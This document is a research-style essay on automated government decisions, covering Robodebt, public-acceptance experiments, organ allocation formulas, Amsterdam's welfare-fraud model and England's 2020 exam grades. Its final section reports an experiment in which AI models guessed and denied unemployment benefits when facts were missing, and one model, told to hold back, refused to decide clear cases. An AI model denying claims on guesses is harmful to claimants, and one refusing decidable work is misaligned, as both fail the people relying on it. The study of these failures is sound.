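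Australia is still planning its general framework, more than three years after the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended one. In November 2024 the Attorney-General's Department began a public consultation on safeguards such as testing systems before use, telling people about automation and keeping a route to human review. From 10 December 2026, a narrower change will require federal agencies and many companies to say in their privacy policies what kinds of serious decisions they make with the help of software. This would not have helped Amato much, because few people look in a privacy policy for the reason they owe money.

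### Would disclosure help people cheat?

The Dutch government had some reason to keep SyRI's fraud checks secret. If everyone knew that officials checked only claims above €20,000, some people would claim €19,900. But that reason hardly applies to the formula for a benefit. Governments publish tax rates even though some people lie about their income, because everybody else needs to know what they owe. Many of the facts that go into a score, such as a person's age, are also hard to fake.

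Even for fraud checks, a government can keep some details from the public and still let some people examine them. The Hague District Court objected that the Dutch law offered nothing to make up for its secrecy, such as an independent review of each project in advance, but it did not demand that the government publish everything. The Idaho judge suggested a court order to stop people from circulating the assessment booklet. The EU's judges let a regulator or court examine trade secrets. An agency can also add random checks, which nobody can avoid by learning the rules, and tell people afterwards why it checked them.

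### Explanations that hide the fault

A clear, true explanation can still fail to reveal what is wrong with a decision. Robodebt's source code would have been little use to Amato, and the kind of explanation the EU's judges suggested might not have helped her either. The department could truthfully have told her that she would have owed nothing if her income for the year had been lower. That would have suggested she owed the debt because she earned too much, when the real problem was that the department had spread her annual income evenly over the year.

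A good explanation should state both the rule and what would have changed the result. If an agency writes, "We divided your yearly pay into equal fortnights," anyone with irregular work can see that the calculation doesn't match how they were paid. A risk score may be impossible to explain in one sentence like this because it combines many small effects. People can still check their own data, but someone else has to check how much weight the score gives each factor.

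### Faults that affect thousands

Individual appeals are a poor way to find systemic faults. Most people do not appeal, and those who do are not a random sample and see only their own case. An Idaho family could show that its budget was too low, but not that the department had built the budget formula from a fifth of its records. Lawyers discovered this because they had sued on behalf of everyone in the programme and could question the department's analyst under oath.

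Appeals are still worth keeping because people know their own circumstances better than anyone else does, and because a pattern of successful appeals is one of the best warnings that a system is faulty. But the agency has to act on that warning, which Robodebt's managers failed to do.

A better rule would require an agency that loses an appeal because of a software error to find everyone else affected and reopen their cases without waiting for them to complain. This is easier with software than with clerks, since the agency can correct the software and rerun it on all its records. Houston's school district could have done this for its teachers, but it did not want to pay for a second analysis.

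## When do people accept decisions made by software?

People tend to consider a decision slightly less fair when software made it, but a government can often remove most of the difference without improving the decision. It can give a reason that refers to the person's own case, or mention that a human reviews the result. Such explanations and reviews can be valuable safeguards, but they raise acceptance even when they are nearly worthless, so acceptance is weak evidence that an agency has the right to decide as it does.

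Most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which people read a short description of a decision and rate it. Researchers randomly vary the details. For example, half the readers might learn that a judge refused bail and the other half that an algorithm did. The difference between the two groups' average ratings measures how much the decision-maker matters to them.

### A small preference for human decisions

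In a German experiment by Starke and Lünich (2020), one of many that *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews, 572 people read about how the European Union sets its annual budget. One group read that politicians decided, another that an AI system decided alone, and a third that politicians passed a budget the system had suggested. All three groups saw the same pie chart of spending. When the AI system had decided alone, people rated the budget about 0.35 points lower on a five-point scale, and rated the process less fair and appropriate by about the same amount.

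When politicians had the final say over the system's suggestion, these ratings were no worse than for politicians working alone. People still thought citizens had less influence over the result, but they rated citizens' influence at only 1.9 out of 5 even when politicians worked alone.

A similar gap appears with court decisions. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked 1,710 Americans about a man called John Smith, who loses in every version of the story: he is refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, kept in jail before his trial on a drugs charge, or given the longest possible sentence for manslaughter. On a seven-point scale, people rated the procedure 0.47 points less fair when an algorithm decided. A second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, found a gap of 0.58 points. But together, the type of decision-maker and whether John got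 a hearing explained only about 3% of the variation in people's ratings.

The gap seems to come largely from doubts about the quality of the algorithm's decisions. Chen and colleagues estimated that 29% of it reflected beliefs about accuracy and 27% beliefs about thoroughness, even though the story described both the judge and the algorithm as highly accurate. Only 2% reflected a belief that John had less chance to put his case to an algorithm. These estimates depend on strong assumptions about what else might affect people's answers. If they are roughly right, the gap could shrink or even reverse as people see software perform well.

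The evidence that people object more to software when more is at stake is weak. In the John Smith experiment, the gap was about the same for a camera as for ten extra years in prison. Waldman and Martin, in *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), seem at first to find that the stakes do matter. They recruited Americans through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. In one group, 294 people each rated 30 decisions by a computer program; in the other, 305 people each rated 30 decisions by humans. They rated their agreement with the statement "This decision is legitimate" on a scale from −100 to +100. Computer decisions about which potholes to fix averaged +2, while those about parole averaged −13.

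However, people also gave lower ratings to human decisions about important matters. Ratings for decisions about health services were lower than for decisions about potholes, by 13 points when the computer decided and 12 when humans did. The computer and humans differed most on policing, where the computer's rating dropped about five points more. So people mostly seem to judge important decisions more strictly, whoever makes them.

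They were also more forgiving of the computer's mistakes. Each extra 10 percentage points of wrong decisions lowered the computer's rating by 11 points and a human's by 15.

### Hearings and reasons

In both John Smith experiments, a hearing raised perceived fairness by about 0.3 points, even when John could only speak to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm. The benefit was about the same for judges and algorithms, so a hearing doesn't narrow the gap between them if both provide one. But people considered an algorithm with a hearing and easily traceable reasoning about as fair as a human judge with neither. A judge with neither is a low standard, though some real proceedings are probably no better.

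Reasons can increase acceptance more if they concern the person's own case. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, had 4,250 Germans judge three refusals. An asylum seeker could not move closer to his sister, a mother did not get a bilingual daycare place, and a student did not get onto a master's course. Each refusal letter either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated. When the letter gave no reason, the automated decision scored about 0.6 points lower than the official's on a seven-point scale. The table gives the average effect of each kind of reason across the three refusals, with the daycare letter as an example.

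| Reason in the daycare letter | Rise in fairness, human decision | Rise in fairness, automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| The authority followed the applicable regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| The general criteria for allocating places | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| The criteria, and that choosing centres further away could have led to an offer | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| The criteria, and that the centres she chose had no place free | 0.82 | 1.22 |

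The last two reasons reduced the gap between human and automated decisions to about 0.2 points. The mother can also act on them, by applying elsewhere or checking whether the centres were really full. She learns nothing from the first, because a public authority always has to follow the applicable regulations, but this reason still made the decision seem fairer.

Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, found a similar result in two experiments, the second with 1,005 people. Explaining the software's recommendation increased trust, whatever form the explanation took. They suggest that people may respond to the government's effort to explain, regardless of the explanation's content. If so, the Australian department could have made its Robodebt letters more acceptable by adding a polite paragraph about the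 law, even though recipients still could not have found the mistake.

The court and letter experiments gave different results on whether explanations help software more than they help people. Traceable reasoning raised the ratings of the judge and the algorithm in John's case equally, whereas a specific reason in a German letter helped the automated decision more than the human one. The results most likely differ because the experiments tested different things. Participants who read about John learned only that somebody could follow the reasoning, while the German participants read an actual reason.

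Explaining an algorithm's result seems to reassure people more than giving them access to the algorithm. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) compared the two in stories about a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanation had the stronger effect on trust, though the effects were not consistent across the two stories. *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the experiment in China and found that explanation again increased trust, but access mattered as well. A single replication can't show that Chinese citizens care more about openness. Groups such as Civio in Spain can use the code to find errors even if access to it does not raise trust.

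### Reassurance from a human reviewer

Mentioning human oversight can make people much more willing to accept a computer's decision. In Waldman and Martin's experiment, ratings of computer decisions averaged −26 when the organisation neither told citizens about the program nor oversaw it, −4 when it told them, and +9 when it hired a professional to oversee the decision. Ratings of decisions made by humans alone averaged −9.

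The story mentioned oversight in only one sentence, but this raised the rating by about as much as cutting the error rate from 40% to 10%. Going by these figures, people would prefer a program that is wrong 30% of the time and has an overseer to one that is wrong 10% of the time and has none. Some readers may have assumed that the professional would correct the errors, which would make this preference more reasonable. Readers may also have given the unsupervised program a low rating partly because they disliked the organisation's secrecy.

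In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested how much a human must do for people to see a decision as fair, using two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration with 7,651 participants. NJB's seminar announcement of the same title describes a comparison between an algorithm alone, a judge alone, and a judge who uses an algorithm. The judge's review was either thorough or brief. The fairness gap between judges and algorithms disappeared when a human kept the final say, even if the human gave the case minimal scrutiny. Chen and colleagues warn that this invites "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate.

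Governments have an incentive to choose brief human reviews over thorough ones, which cost much more and may not win more public support. In Australia, officials must approve whatever home-care funding the algorithm sets. Their role would probably reassure many survey respondents who weren't told that the officials cannot change the amount.

Having a human reviewer closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. This may be because a judge is less reassuring to people who expect judges to treat them unfairly.

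Politics alone does not seem to explain the difference. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* found in three experiments that liberal-leaning people were more willing to trust AI verdicts and act on them. The experiments were about moral questions and did not test whether a human reviewer made the verdicts more acceptable.

### Benefit claimants and everyone else

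Most people in these studies have never depended on the kind of decision they are rating. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) therefore compared people who claim benefits with people who do not. Participants chose between a public servant and an AI program that was faster but wrongly rejected more applications, answering on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the program).

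Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to accept the software, by about six points on average, in both a sample of 987 Americans and a sample of 1,462 people in the United Kingdom. The difference is small, but it appeared at every combination of speed and accuracy in both countries. About half of the UK sample claimed Universal Credit, a benefit for which the government had announced it would use AI.

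People who did not claim benefits also overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the program, by six points in the American study and four in the British one, even though the British study paid them for accurate guesses. Knowing a claimant or having once claimed benefits did not noticeably improve their guesses. British claimants, however, guessed non-claimants' views almost exactly. A minister who relies on a national poll will therefore mostly learn the views of people who don't need the benefit and who tend to misjudge what claimants want.

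On average, people in both the US and Britain would accept about 0.2 percentage points more wrongful rejections for every 1% cut in waiting time. A third experiment, in which 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs, gave the same figure. To get a decision a week sooner, Americans would accept 2.4 points more wrongful rejections and the British would accept 5. But the human decision took eight weeks in the American version and four in the British one, so a week was twice as large a share of the British wait.

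Telling British participants that claimants could ask for redress after an unfair rejection had no significant effect on these choices. This seems to conflict with *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025), which reports another UK experiment, on tax, welfare and bail. Trust in government fell sharply, and people's sense of control also fell, when the descriptions suggested that people could not challenge the AI's decisions. Perhaps people already assume they have a right of appeal, so only learning that it is missing changes their views.

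### Trust in the agency and unwelcome results

Wuttke and colleagues also found that describing AI as efficient raised trust in government but made people feel they had less control. Trust and perceived control both fell when the description stressed that officials could not understand the system or could not easily stop depending on it. The researchers fear that governments will adopt AI widely because it works well at first, and that the public will discover these problems only when it is hard to go back.

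Reassuring people about AI in general does not seem to help much. In a 2023 Belgian experiment that *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* also summarises, general information about ethical AI hardly changed people's trust or their support for a policy. Their existing trust in government or AI and their privacy concerns predicted their answers better. People's views of a program may also affect their trust in government, because the welfare programs that Dong and colleagues' participants liked least were the ones they said would damage that trust most.

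These experiments provide less evidence about how much people care whether they win. John Smith always loses and the German letters are all refusals, so neither study can compare winners with losers. The moral verdicts provide some evidence, since people trusted them more when the AI agreed with their values. Agreement affected trust about as much as people's general attitude to AI did. Some people may therefore call a system fair only because they like its answers.

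People can accept a result they dislike, as Tyler's work on fair procedure would suggest. Fulay (2026) tested this in *AI and Collective Decisions* with a working system in which an AI interviewer asked people about their experiences of policy issues, and an interactive display showed these experiences beside the predicted support for each policy. In an experiment with 181 people, using the display increased perceived legitimacy and trust, although everybody encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. This is encouraging, but the AI helped people understand one another and did not rule on anybody's case, and losing an argument about policy is easier to accept than losing a benefit.

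### What acceptance can show about the right to decide

Participants in the vignette experiments did not lose money or go to jail, and most of the experiments mentioned an "algorithm" or "computer program" without describing it further. People may react much more strongly to real decisions, as British students did in 2020 when an algorithm helped set their exam grades. They may also react less, because they often don't know that software was involved. Waldman and Martin's participants knew exactly how often the program was wrong, but hardly anyone who received a Robodebt letter knew how often that system made mistakes.

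Even a perfect survey of perceived fairness would not show whether an agency has the right to decide. If 90% of Australians had considered income averaging fair, the government would still have had no legal basis for Deanna Amato's debt, and she would still not have owed it. Stone and Mittelstadt's objection that how power is used does not determine who may hold it applies to these surveys too. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a government could exploit their findings by holding long hearings that never change the outcome, or by giving soothing but untrue explanations.

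The public can also reject a system that deserves its support. If software lets a city jail fewer people without more missed court dates, a preference for human judges is a weak reason to keep jailing more.

Public attitudes still matter because people who distrust a benefits system may not apply for money they need, and courts depend on people obeying rulings they dislike. Objections can also point to real faults. Claimants may be wary of AI because they know how much harm a wrongful rejection does, which the system's designers may not know.

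People's acceptance of an automated system is better evidence of its legitimacy if they still accept it after learning how it works. A government could test this by telling survey respondents the error rate, what the human reviewer can change and how long each review takes, then reporting claimants' answers separately from everyone else's. Strong support would then suggest that the system fits the public's own standards, which is roughly what Beetham thought legitimacy required. It would still not amount to democratic approval, because a survey cannot give an agency a power that the legislature has withheld.

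## Did the public accept systems that were built with more care?

Careful design has helped some automated systems last, but it has not reliably won acceptance. American patients, doctors and statisticians argued for a decade over a new formula for allocating kidneys, which was introduced in 2014 and is still in use, with changes. The UK's formula for allocating livers is also still in use, though critics say it disadvantages younger patients. England's exam regulator consulted the public in 2020 on how to award grades without exams, but the grades were withdrawn after four days. Amsterdam spent years trying to build a fair way of selecting welfare applications for investigation, then gave up after a live trial.

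### The kidney plan that favoured the young

Nearly 100,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney, far more than donors can supply. When a donor dies without choosing a recipient, software ranks the patients waiting, and hospitals receive offers in that order. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules under federal oversight, and a nonprofit called UNOS ran the system throughout the period described here.

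In *Voices in the Code*, Robinson describes how a group of patients, surgeons, data scientists and officials replaced the rules for allocating donated kidneys between 2004 and 2014. The old rules relied mainly on how long a person had been on the waiting list. Under this seemingly fair system, a kidney capable of working for decades could go to somebody with a few years to live, while a young patient got one that soon wore out. The rules also favoured people whose doctors had listed them early, who were disproportionately white.

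The first plan, called life years from transplant, was to rank patients by how much longer each would live with the kidney than on dialysis. Suppose a 25-year-old would live 15 more years on dialysis and 40 with the kidney, while a 60-year-old would live 5 more years on dialysis and 12 with the kidney. The younger patient would gain 25 years and the older one 7, so the younger patient would rank first.

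In February 2007 the planners presented this idea to hundreds of people at an airport hotel in Dallas. They showed a graph in which people in their twenties would get 23% of kidneys instead of 7%, while the share going to people in their fifties would fall by about half. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer, spoke at the meeting. He had polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that slowly destroys the kidneys, but he ran marathons and had looked after himself for decades. He argued that the plan would punish him for this, because he would have had a much better chance of getting a kidney if his own had failed when he was younger.

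Robinson described the meeting in a panel discussion transcribed by Hendrix (2023) in *Voices in the Code*, an article named after the book. He thinks objections like Grawe's helped to defeat the plan. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) gives the official explanation that the plan was too complex. A patient's rank could change greatly from one kidney to the next, so hospitals would not know whom to keep ready for surgery. Both explanations may be true.

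The planners then considered giving priority to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. They dropped the idea in 2011 after receiving advice that it might count as age discrimination.

### Fifty simulations and a compromise

The committee in charge ran more than 50 simulations of different rules. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System* (2013) compares the main designs by the years of life they would add and the share of kidneys that would go to people over 50:

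| Design | Years of life gained | Share going to over-50s |
|---|---|---|
| Life years from transplant, with kidneys shared nationally | 34,026 | 10% |
| Life years from transplant | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching and longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Longevity matching | 8,380 | 52% |

The committee chose the last design, which gives up about three-quarters of the largest possible gain. People over 50 made up 63% of the waiting list, and the committee considered the trade-off a fair compromise. Some of the experts were still angry years later, which is understandable, since more than 25,000 years of life is a lot to give up for a more even distribution. But the table let everybody see what would be lost before the rule took effect, a chance that Dutch parents and Robodebt's targets never had.

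Longevity matching applies to only some of the kidneys. The software scores each adult patient on age, time on dialysis, diabetes and previous transplants. The 20% of patients with the longest expected survival get priority for the best 20% of kidneys, although children and a few other groups come before them. For most other kidneys, waiting time still matters a great deal, but it is now counted from the start of dialysis, even if a doctor adds the patient to the list years later. Patients whose immune systems would reject almost any donor's kidney also get extra priority.

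OPTN's *Interim Report to the Board of Directors* (2013) counts 225 public comments on this design, with 121 in support and 96 opposed. Forty-three of the opponents worried about older patients. The committee replied that there was no age limit, and that a 50-year-old could still be in the top group if they had no diabetes, no earlier transplant and no need for dialysis yet. But by the network's own figures, 97% of patients aged 18 to 25 were in that group and nobody over 55 was.

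The committee also refused to adjust the score for polycystic kidney disease. Its simulation predicted that transplants for people over 50 with the disease would fall from 615 a year to 515. Patients like Grawe had stopped the plan that would have hurt them most, but they still expected to be somewhat worse off.

The people who took part were also not a representative group. Grawe learned of the Dallas meeting through a patient organisation, and another campaigner heard about the process because his kidney doctor was on the committee. Participants had to be able to fly across the country and give up a day. In an email that later became public, a chief executive of UNOS compared public participation to hanging a toddler's drawing on the wall. Robinson's answer is that the experts ended up with something very different from what they had wanted. This seems a good test of whether participation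 was more than a show.

### Audits and a late correction

The new rules took effect in December 2014. Four years later, *KAS Turns Four*, by three UNOS employees (Stewart, Wilk and Klassen, 2019), found that the share of kidneys going to Black patients had risen from about 32% to nearly 40%, then settled at 34%, close to their share of the waiting list. The share of transplants going to people over 65 fell at first from 23% to 18%, but had almost recovered by 2018. The network had hoped to waste fewer of the lower-quality kidneys, but hospitals still discarded about 60% of them.

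The audit also found that patients in the best-served part of the country got kidneys 17 times as fast as those in the worst-served. The network offered most kidneys first within local zones, but Robinson found scarcely any mention of this in ten years of documents. The debate had concentrated on the balance between young and old patients, which the formula could easily change. Change came through a 2017 lawsuit over lungs, brought by Miriam Holman, a New York patient who could not get one from just across the state border. UNOS later replaced the zones with distance from the donor's hospital, according to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020).

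Later research is less favourable on race. *Access to Transplant for African American and Latino Patients* (2025) followed 290,763 people on the list between 2015 and mid-2023. Black patients received kidneys at a rate 7% lower than white patients, and Latino patients at a rate 12% lower. After adjustment for demographic and clinical differences, the gaps grew to 22% and 27%. The UNOS audit had compared Black patients' share of transplants with their share of the list, and those shares can look balanced even if Black patients wait longer.

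One source of unfairness lay outside the allocation formula. Patients not yet on dialysis start earning waiting time when their kidney function falls to 20 or below on a standard scale. Laboratories estimate this number from a blood test, and some of their equations raised it for Black patients. If the adjustment added 15%, a Black patient's result of 18 would become about 21, and the patient would earn no waiting time, while a white patient with the same blood test would start earning it.

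The US transplant network, OPTN, banned race-inclusive equations for estimating kidney function (eGFR) in July 2022. From January 2023, it also required hospitals to identify Black patients who had lost waiting time because of these equations and restore that time, as OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* explains. By June 2025, 21,119 people had received a correction, typically of 1.7 years, according to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026). The study it reports linked the policy to an immediate rise of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black patients and found no significant change for other patients. The network did not introduce the policy at random, so the rise may have had other causes.

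It is impressive that the agency looked for everyone its software had harmed instead of waiting for appeals, but the effort was late and incomplete. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that of 274 eligible patients at one hospital, 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records and nine had died. In 2013 the committee had declined to give patients credit for time with poor kidney function before they joined the waiting list, partly because no central record of test results existed. A decade later, missing records kept some patients from regaining waiting time they should already have had.

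### The UK's liver score

The UK began using a national formula for most livers from brain-dead donors in March 2018. Until then, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose a patient largely by need. The new software predicts how long each patient will survive without a transplant and how long with this particular liver. It offers the liver to the patient for whom the difference, called the transplant benefit score, is largest.

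The designers took a good deal of care. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe testing the models on patient records they had not used to build them. A patient charity had a seat on the group that advised on the score, according to the British Liver Trust's *New system for allocating livers for transplant is now live*. In the system's first two years, fewer people died waiting for a liver, and survival after a transplant did not get worse.

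However, the score also moved livers from younger patients to older ones, probably because it counts only survival over the next five years. Suppose a 30-year-old would live for 3.5 of those years without a transplant and 4.8 with one, while a 62-year-old would live for 1.5 without and 4.3 with. The older patient comes first, with a gain of 2.8 years against 1.3, even if the younger one could expect to live another 40 years with the liver.

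The rejected American plan and the British score were both designed to maximise benefit, but they favoured opposite age groups, largely because they counted benefit over different lengths of time. Statisticians can say how reliable a forecast is after five years or twenty, but they have no special authority to decide whether a young person's later decades should count. Supporters of the British score can point out that death rates on the waiting list became more equal across ages, so the score may have corrected an earlier disadvantage for older patients.

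The scheme was still running 90 months after its launch, when NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* examined its effects. The health service has been reviewing whether to keep the scheme in its present form, and the British Liver Trust has been collecting the views of patients and their families to inform the decision.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to show that a city could use software against welfare fraud without repeating the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Its system, Smart Check, flagged new applications for social assistance that seemed to need further investigation, and an employee then checked them.

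Amsterdam used 15 pieces of information about each application and left out sensitive characteristics such as nationality. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each factor, so an official can see what raised a score. In its entry in the national algorithm register, the city described its tests for bias by age, country of birth and nationality, and promised to decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents.

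The first tests showed bias against migrants and men even though the system left out nationality, according to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*. To correct this, the city reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others.

A common version of this correction reweights past cases. Suppose the records contain 500 migrants and 500 other applicants, and officials found problems with 300 of the migrants' applications and 100 of the others'. If problems were unrelated to migration, each group would have 200. So each problem case counts as two-thirds of a case if the applicant is a migrant and as two cases if not. The model is then trained on data with no overall link between being a migrant and having a problem. This is the right correction if the whole difference came from officials being more suspicious of migrants, but it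 introduces a new error if some of the difference was real.

The city's council of benefit recipients objected to the project, but the city tested the revised model on real applications anyway. The model was biased again, this time against women and Dutch nationals. MIT Technology Review (2025), which investigated with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, reports that the pilot showed the system was neither fair nor effective. The city then dropped it.

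The reversal could have come from a correction that was fitted to old cases and overshot on new ones, or from chance in a short trial, so it does not prove that bias is impossible to remove. Still, stopping seems the right decision, because the city would otherwise have had to keep testing and adjusting the model on people applying for basic support, for little or no improvement over its own staff.

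Amsterdam stopped after seeing its own results, so it is not really a case of public rejection. Benefit recipients had rejected the idea earlier, but the city had continued anyway. Much of the work on bias also overlooked how little honest applicants had to gain, since a fairer method of choosing suspects offers them only a smaller chance of unjust suspicion. The city deserves credit for giving the journalists several versions of the model and the pilot data, which is how outsiders learned so much about the failure.

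### England's exam grades in 2020

In 2020 the pandemic forced England to cancel its A-levels, the exams at about age 18 that largely determine university places. Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. The regulator, Ofqual, expected teachers to be generous and wanted grades to keep roughly the same value as in other years, so it adjusted the estimated grades. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) calls the method the direct centre-level performance approach, where a "centre" is usually a school.

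The method started from the grades that earlier pupils at the school had received in the subject. It then allowed for whether this year's pupils had done better or worse than their predecessors in their exams at 16. For each grade:

share of this year's pupils = past share + r × (share predicted for this year's pupils − share predicted for earlier pupils)

Here r is the proportion of pupils for whom Ofqual had earlier exam results, and the two predictions come from national data. Suppose 10% of a school's chemistry pupils used to get an A. Based on earlier results, the predictions are 14% for this year's pupils and 12% for the previous pupils. If r is 1, the school's share of As becomes 10 + (14 − 12), or 12%. In a class of 25, the three pupils at the top of the teacher's ranking get an A or better. The fourth gets a B regardless of her written work, even if her teacher was certain she deserved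 an A.

Ofqual made an exception for very small classes, giving more weight to teachers' grades because a few past results are a poor guide. This probably helped private schools, which more often teach small classes.

The results came out on 13 August. The Guardian reported that the process had lowered 39.1% of about 700,000 teacher assessments and raised 2.2%. It had lowered 3.5% by two grades or more. The share of top grades across England, Wales and Northern Ireland was still the highest ever, at 27.9%. But pupils were comparing their grades with the ones their own teachers had given them, rather than with those of last year's class.

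The anger was also about class. Carr (2020), in *A-level results 2020*, reported that poorer pupils' grades had fallen further from their teachers' assessments than those of better-off pupils, though Ofqual had found "no evidence" of bias. Ofqual replied in *Annex Q* (2020) that the adjustments were similar overall, and that at the top grades they were larger for better-off pupils. This may have been right, but averages across social classes could not show that an excellent pupil's grade was fair if nobody at her school had ever got an A*.

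On 17 August the authorities decided to give pupils the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. Pupils whose calculated grade was lower were no longer worse off, but grades lost value compared with other years, which the exercise was meant to prevent.

Ofqual had consulted on its approach that spring, so the principle was public. In an email later released to Schools Week (2021), one correspondent told the government that pupils deserved grades "on their own merit and not a computer algorithm" and warned that the formula would judge them by their schools' past results. HEPI's *Ofqual’s Summer Symposium, Slide 12*, an opinion piece published before the results, predicted that the process might overrule up to 30% of teachers' grades and complained that the details were still obscure. Both warnings were right. Ofqual had heard the main objection through the consultation, but could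 hardly meet it without abandoning its aim of keeping grades steady.

### Why kidneys and exam grades turned out differently

Whether participants could change the result explains part of the contrast. Kidney patients helped to defeat the plan the experts preferred. People who answered Ofqual's consultation could comment on how to hold grades down, but the decision to do so had already been made. Amsterdam's benefit recipients could object to fraud checks by software but could not stop them. These cases suggest that consulting people achieves little if the agency has already decided the point they care about most.

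Openness mattered mostly because of its timing. The kidney planners' graph provoked an angry reaction seven years before any rule took effect, when they could still change course and lose only time. England's pupils knew the general principle, but they first saw its effect on their own grades when universities were already filling places. If Ofqual had published in June how many grades it expected to lower, and at which kinds of school, it would probably have faced the same protest with two months to respond.

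Scarcity may matter even more. Everybody understands that giving a kidney to one patient means another goes without, so an opponent of one rule has to propose another. Ofqual was also rationing, since top grades lose their value if everyone has them, but teachers had already awarded the higher grades and the government could quickly restore them. Protests can't produce the 90,000 kidneys that patients need. People put up with a rule when there is no alternative, even if they don't think it's fair.

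Protest is also easier when people can see what they have lost. More than a quarter of a million lowered grades appeared on one morning, and pupils knew how their teachers had rated them. The Hertie School notes that the failures were visible to many people at once, and a London student, Curtis Parfitt Ford, started a petition. A liver patient who dies waiting may never learn that a different formula would have offered her an organ. The lack of protest over transplant formulas is therefore weaker evidence of acceptance than it looks.

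Trust in doctors may help the transplant systems, and memories of the benefits scandal may have hurt Amsterdam's system. This would fit the experiments in which people's existing trust in government predicted their view of its software. But none of the four histories includes measurements of trust before and after, so it is easy to use trust to explain any outcome.

The chance to revise a system has clearer effects. The kidney network could give back lost waiting time, and in 2022 it asked the transplant community to weigh priorities for its next set of rules. OPTN (2022) counts 431 participants, which is few compared with the nearly 100,000 patients on the list. A-level pupils needed their grades within days, so a promise to improve the formula next year was useless to them. Amsterdam ran a pilot so that it could stop if it needed to, and it did stop. Revision can keep a flawed system in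 use because its faults can be corrected, but some people die before the correction is made.

Four cases cannot show which of these explanations is right, because there are more explanations than cases and the two transplant systems share most of the advantages: obvious scarcity, medical authority, some patient involvement and regular audits. Researchers also write more about unusual successes and spectacular failures than about systems that drew little attention. A better test would be for several cities to introduce the same kind of benefit check, with claimants helping to write the rules in a randomly chosen subset of them. Claimants in all the cities would then be asked whether they considered the checks fair.

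## What would more capable AI fix, and what would it leave unchanged?

More capable AI could prevent many of the mistakes that earlier systems made because they had too little information about a person. It would not make an unlawful rule lawful or stop a government from wanting to save money. Robodebt's software could only compare and divide numbers. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a file, question an applicant, apply a statute and write out reasons. An AI agent, which can also take actions such as sending requests, could have asked Deanna Amato's employer for her payslips and found that she owed almost nothing. But it would probably also have billed her from an average if the department had instructed it to.

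As of late 2026, governments mostly use these models to advise officials or select cases. The evidence on how well the models would decide cases comes from experiments. Many of these tested models that companies have since replaced, so the newest models may do better than the results suggest.

### Noticing that evidence is missing

Michigan's fraud software and the Dutch benefits agency both treated an unanswered letter as grounds for taking money away. A system that can ask questions would still make this mistake if it failed to detect when it needed to ask.

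Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, tested this with Colorado's labour department. They wrote 250 questions about unemployment benefits, using the guidance the state gives its own staff, and left crucial facts out of 56% of them. In one example, a worker quits a week after his employer cuts his pay from $35 to $25 an hour. Under Colorado's guidance, the answer depends on whether the cut was unreasonable and whether the worker objected to it. The description omits whether he objected and whether the employer cut everyone's pay, so a careful official would ask.

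All the AI systems received the relevant law and guidance. The table shows how often they gave the right answer, which was "inconclusive" when facts were missing. For the last two columns, the researchers told the models to withhold judgment if they lacked critical information.

| System | All facts given | Facts missing | All facts given, told to hold back | Facts missing, told to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
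| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | – | – |

With ordinary instructions, the systems scored an average of only 15% when facts were missing. Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 94 of 139 such cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. These instructions called for a "clear determination", which may have encouraged guessing, but an agency that wants quick decisions might easily write the same thing. Telling GPT 5.2 to hold back mostly stopped the guessing, but it then refused to decide many clear cases.

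Afane and colleagues got much better results by splitting the work into steps. One AI step listed everything the law required, another checked each item against the facts, and a third reviewed the result. This method was right 89% of the time on both kinds of case, even though it used Sonnet 4.5, which had found so few gaps on its own. When the researchers combined the checking and reviewing steps, accuracy on cases with missing facts fell to 70%. The procedure around a model can therefore matter more than the choice of model.

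Real files are messier than these questions, because people contradict each other and give incomplete answers. Still, better AI could probably do more to fix this failure than any other. An AI agent could have asked employers for the records behind most of Robodebt's mismatches at little cost. The government could then have afforded to run the scheme honestly, though it would have raised far less money than the government wanted.

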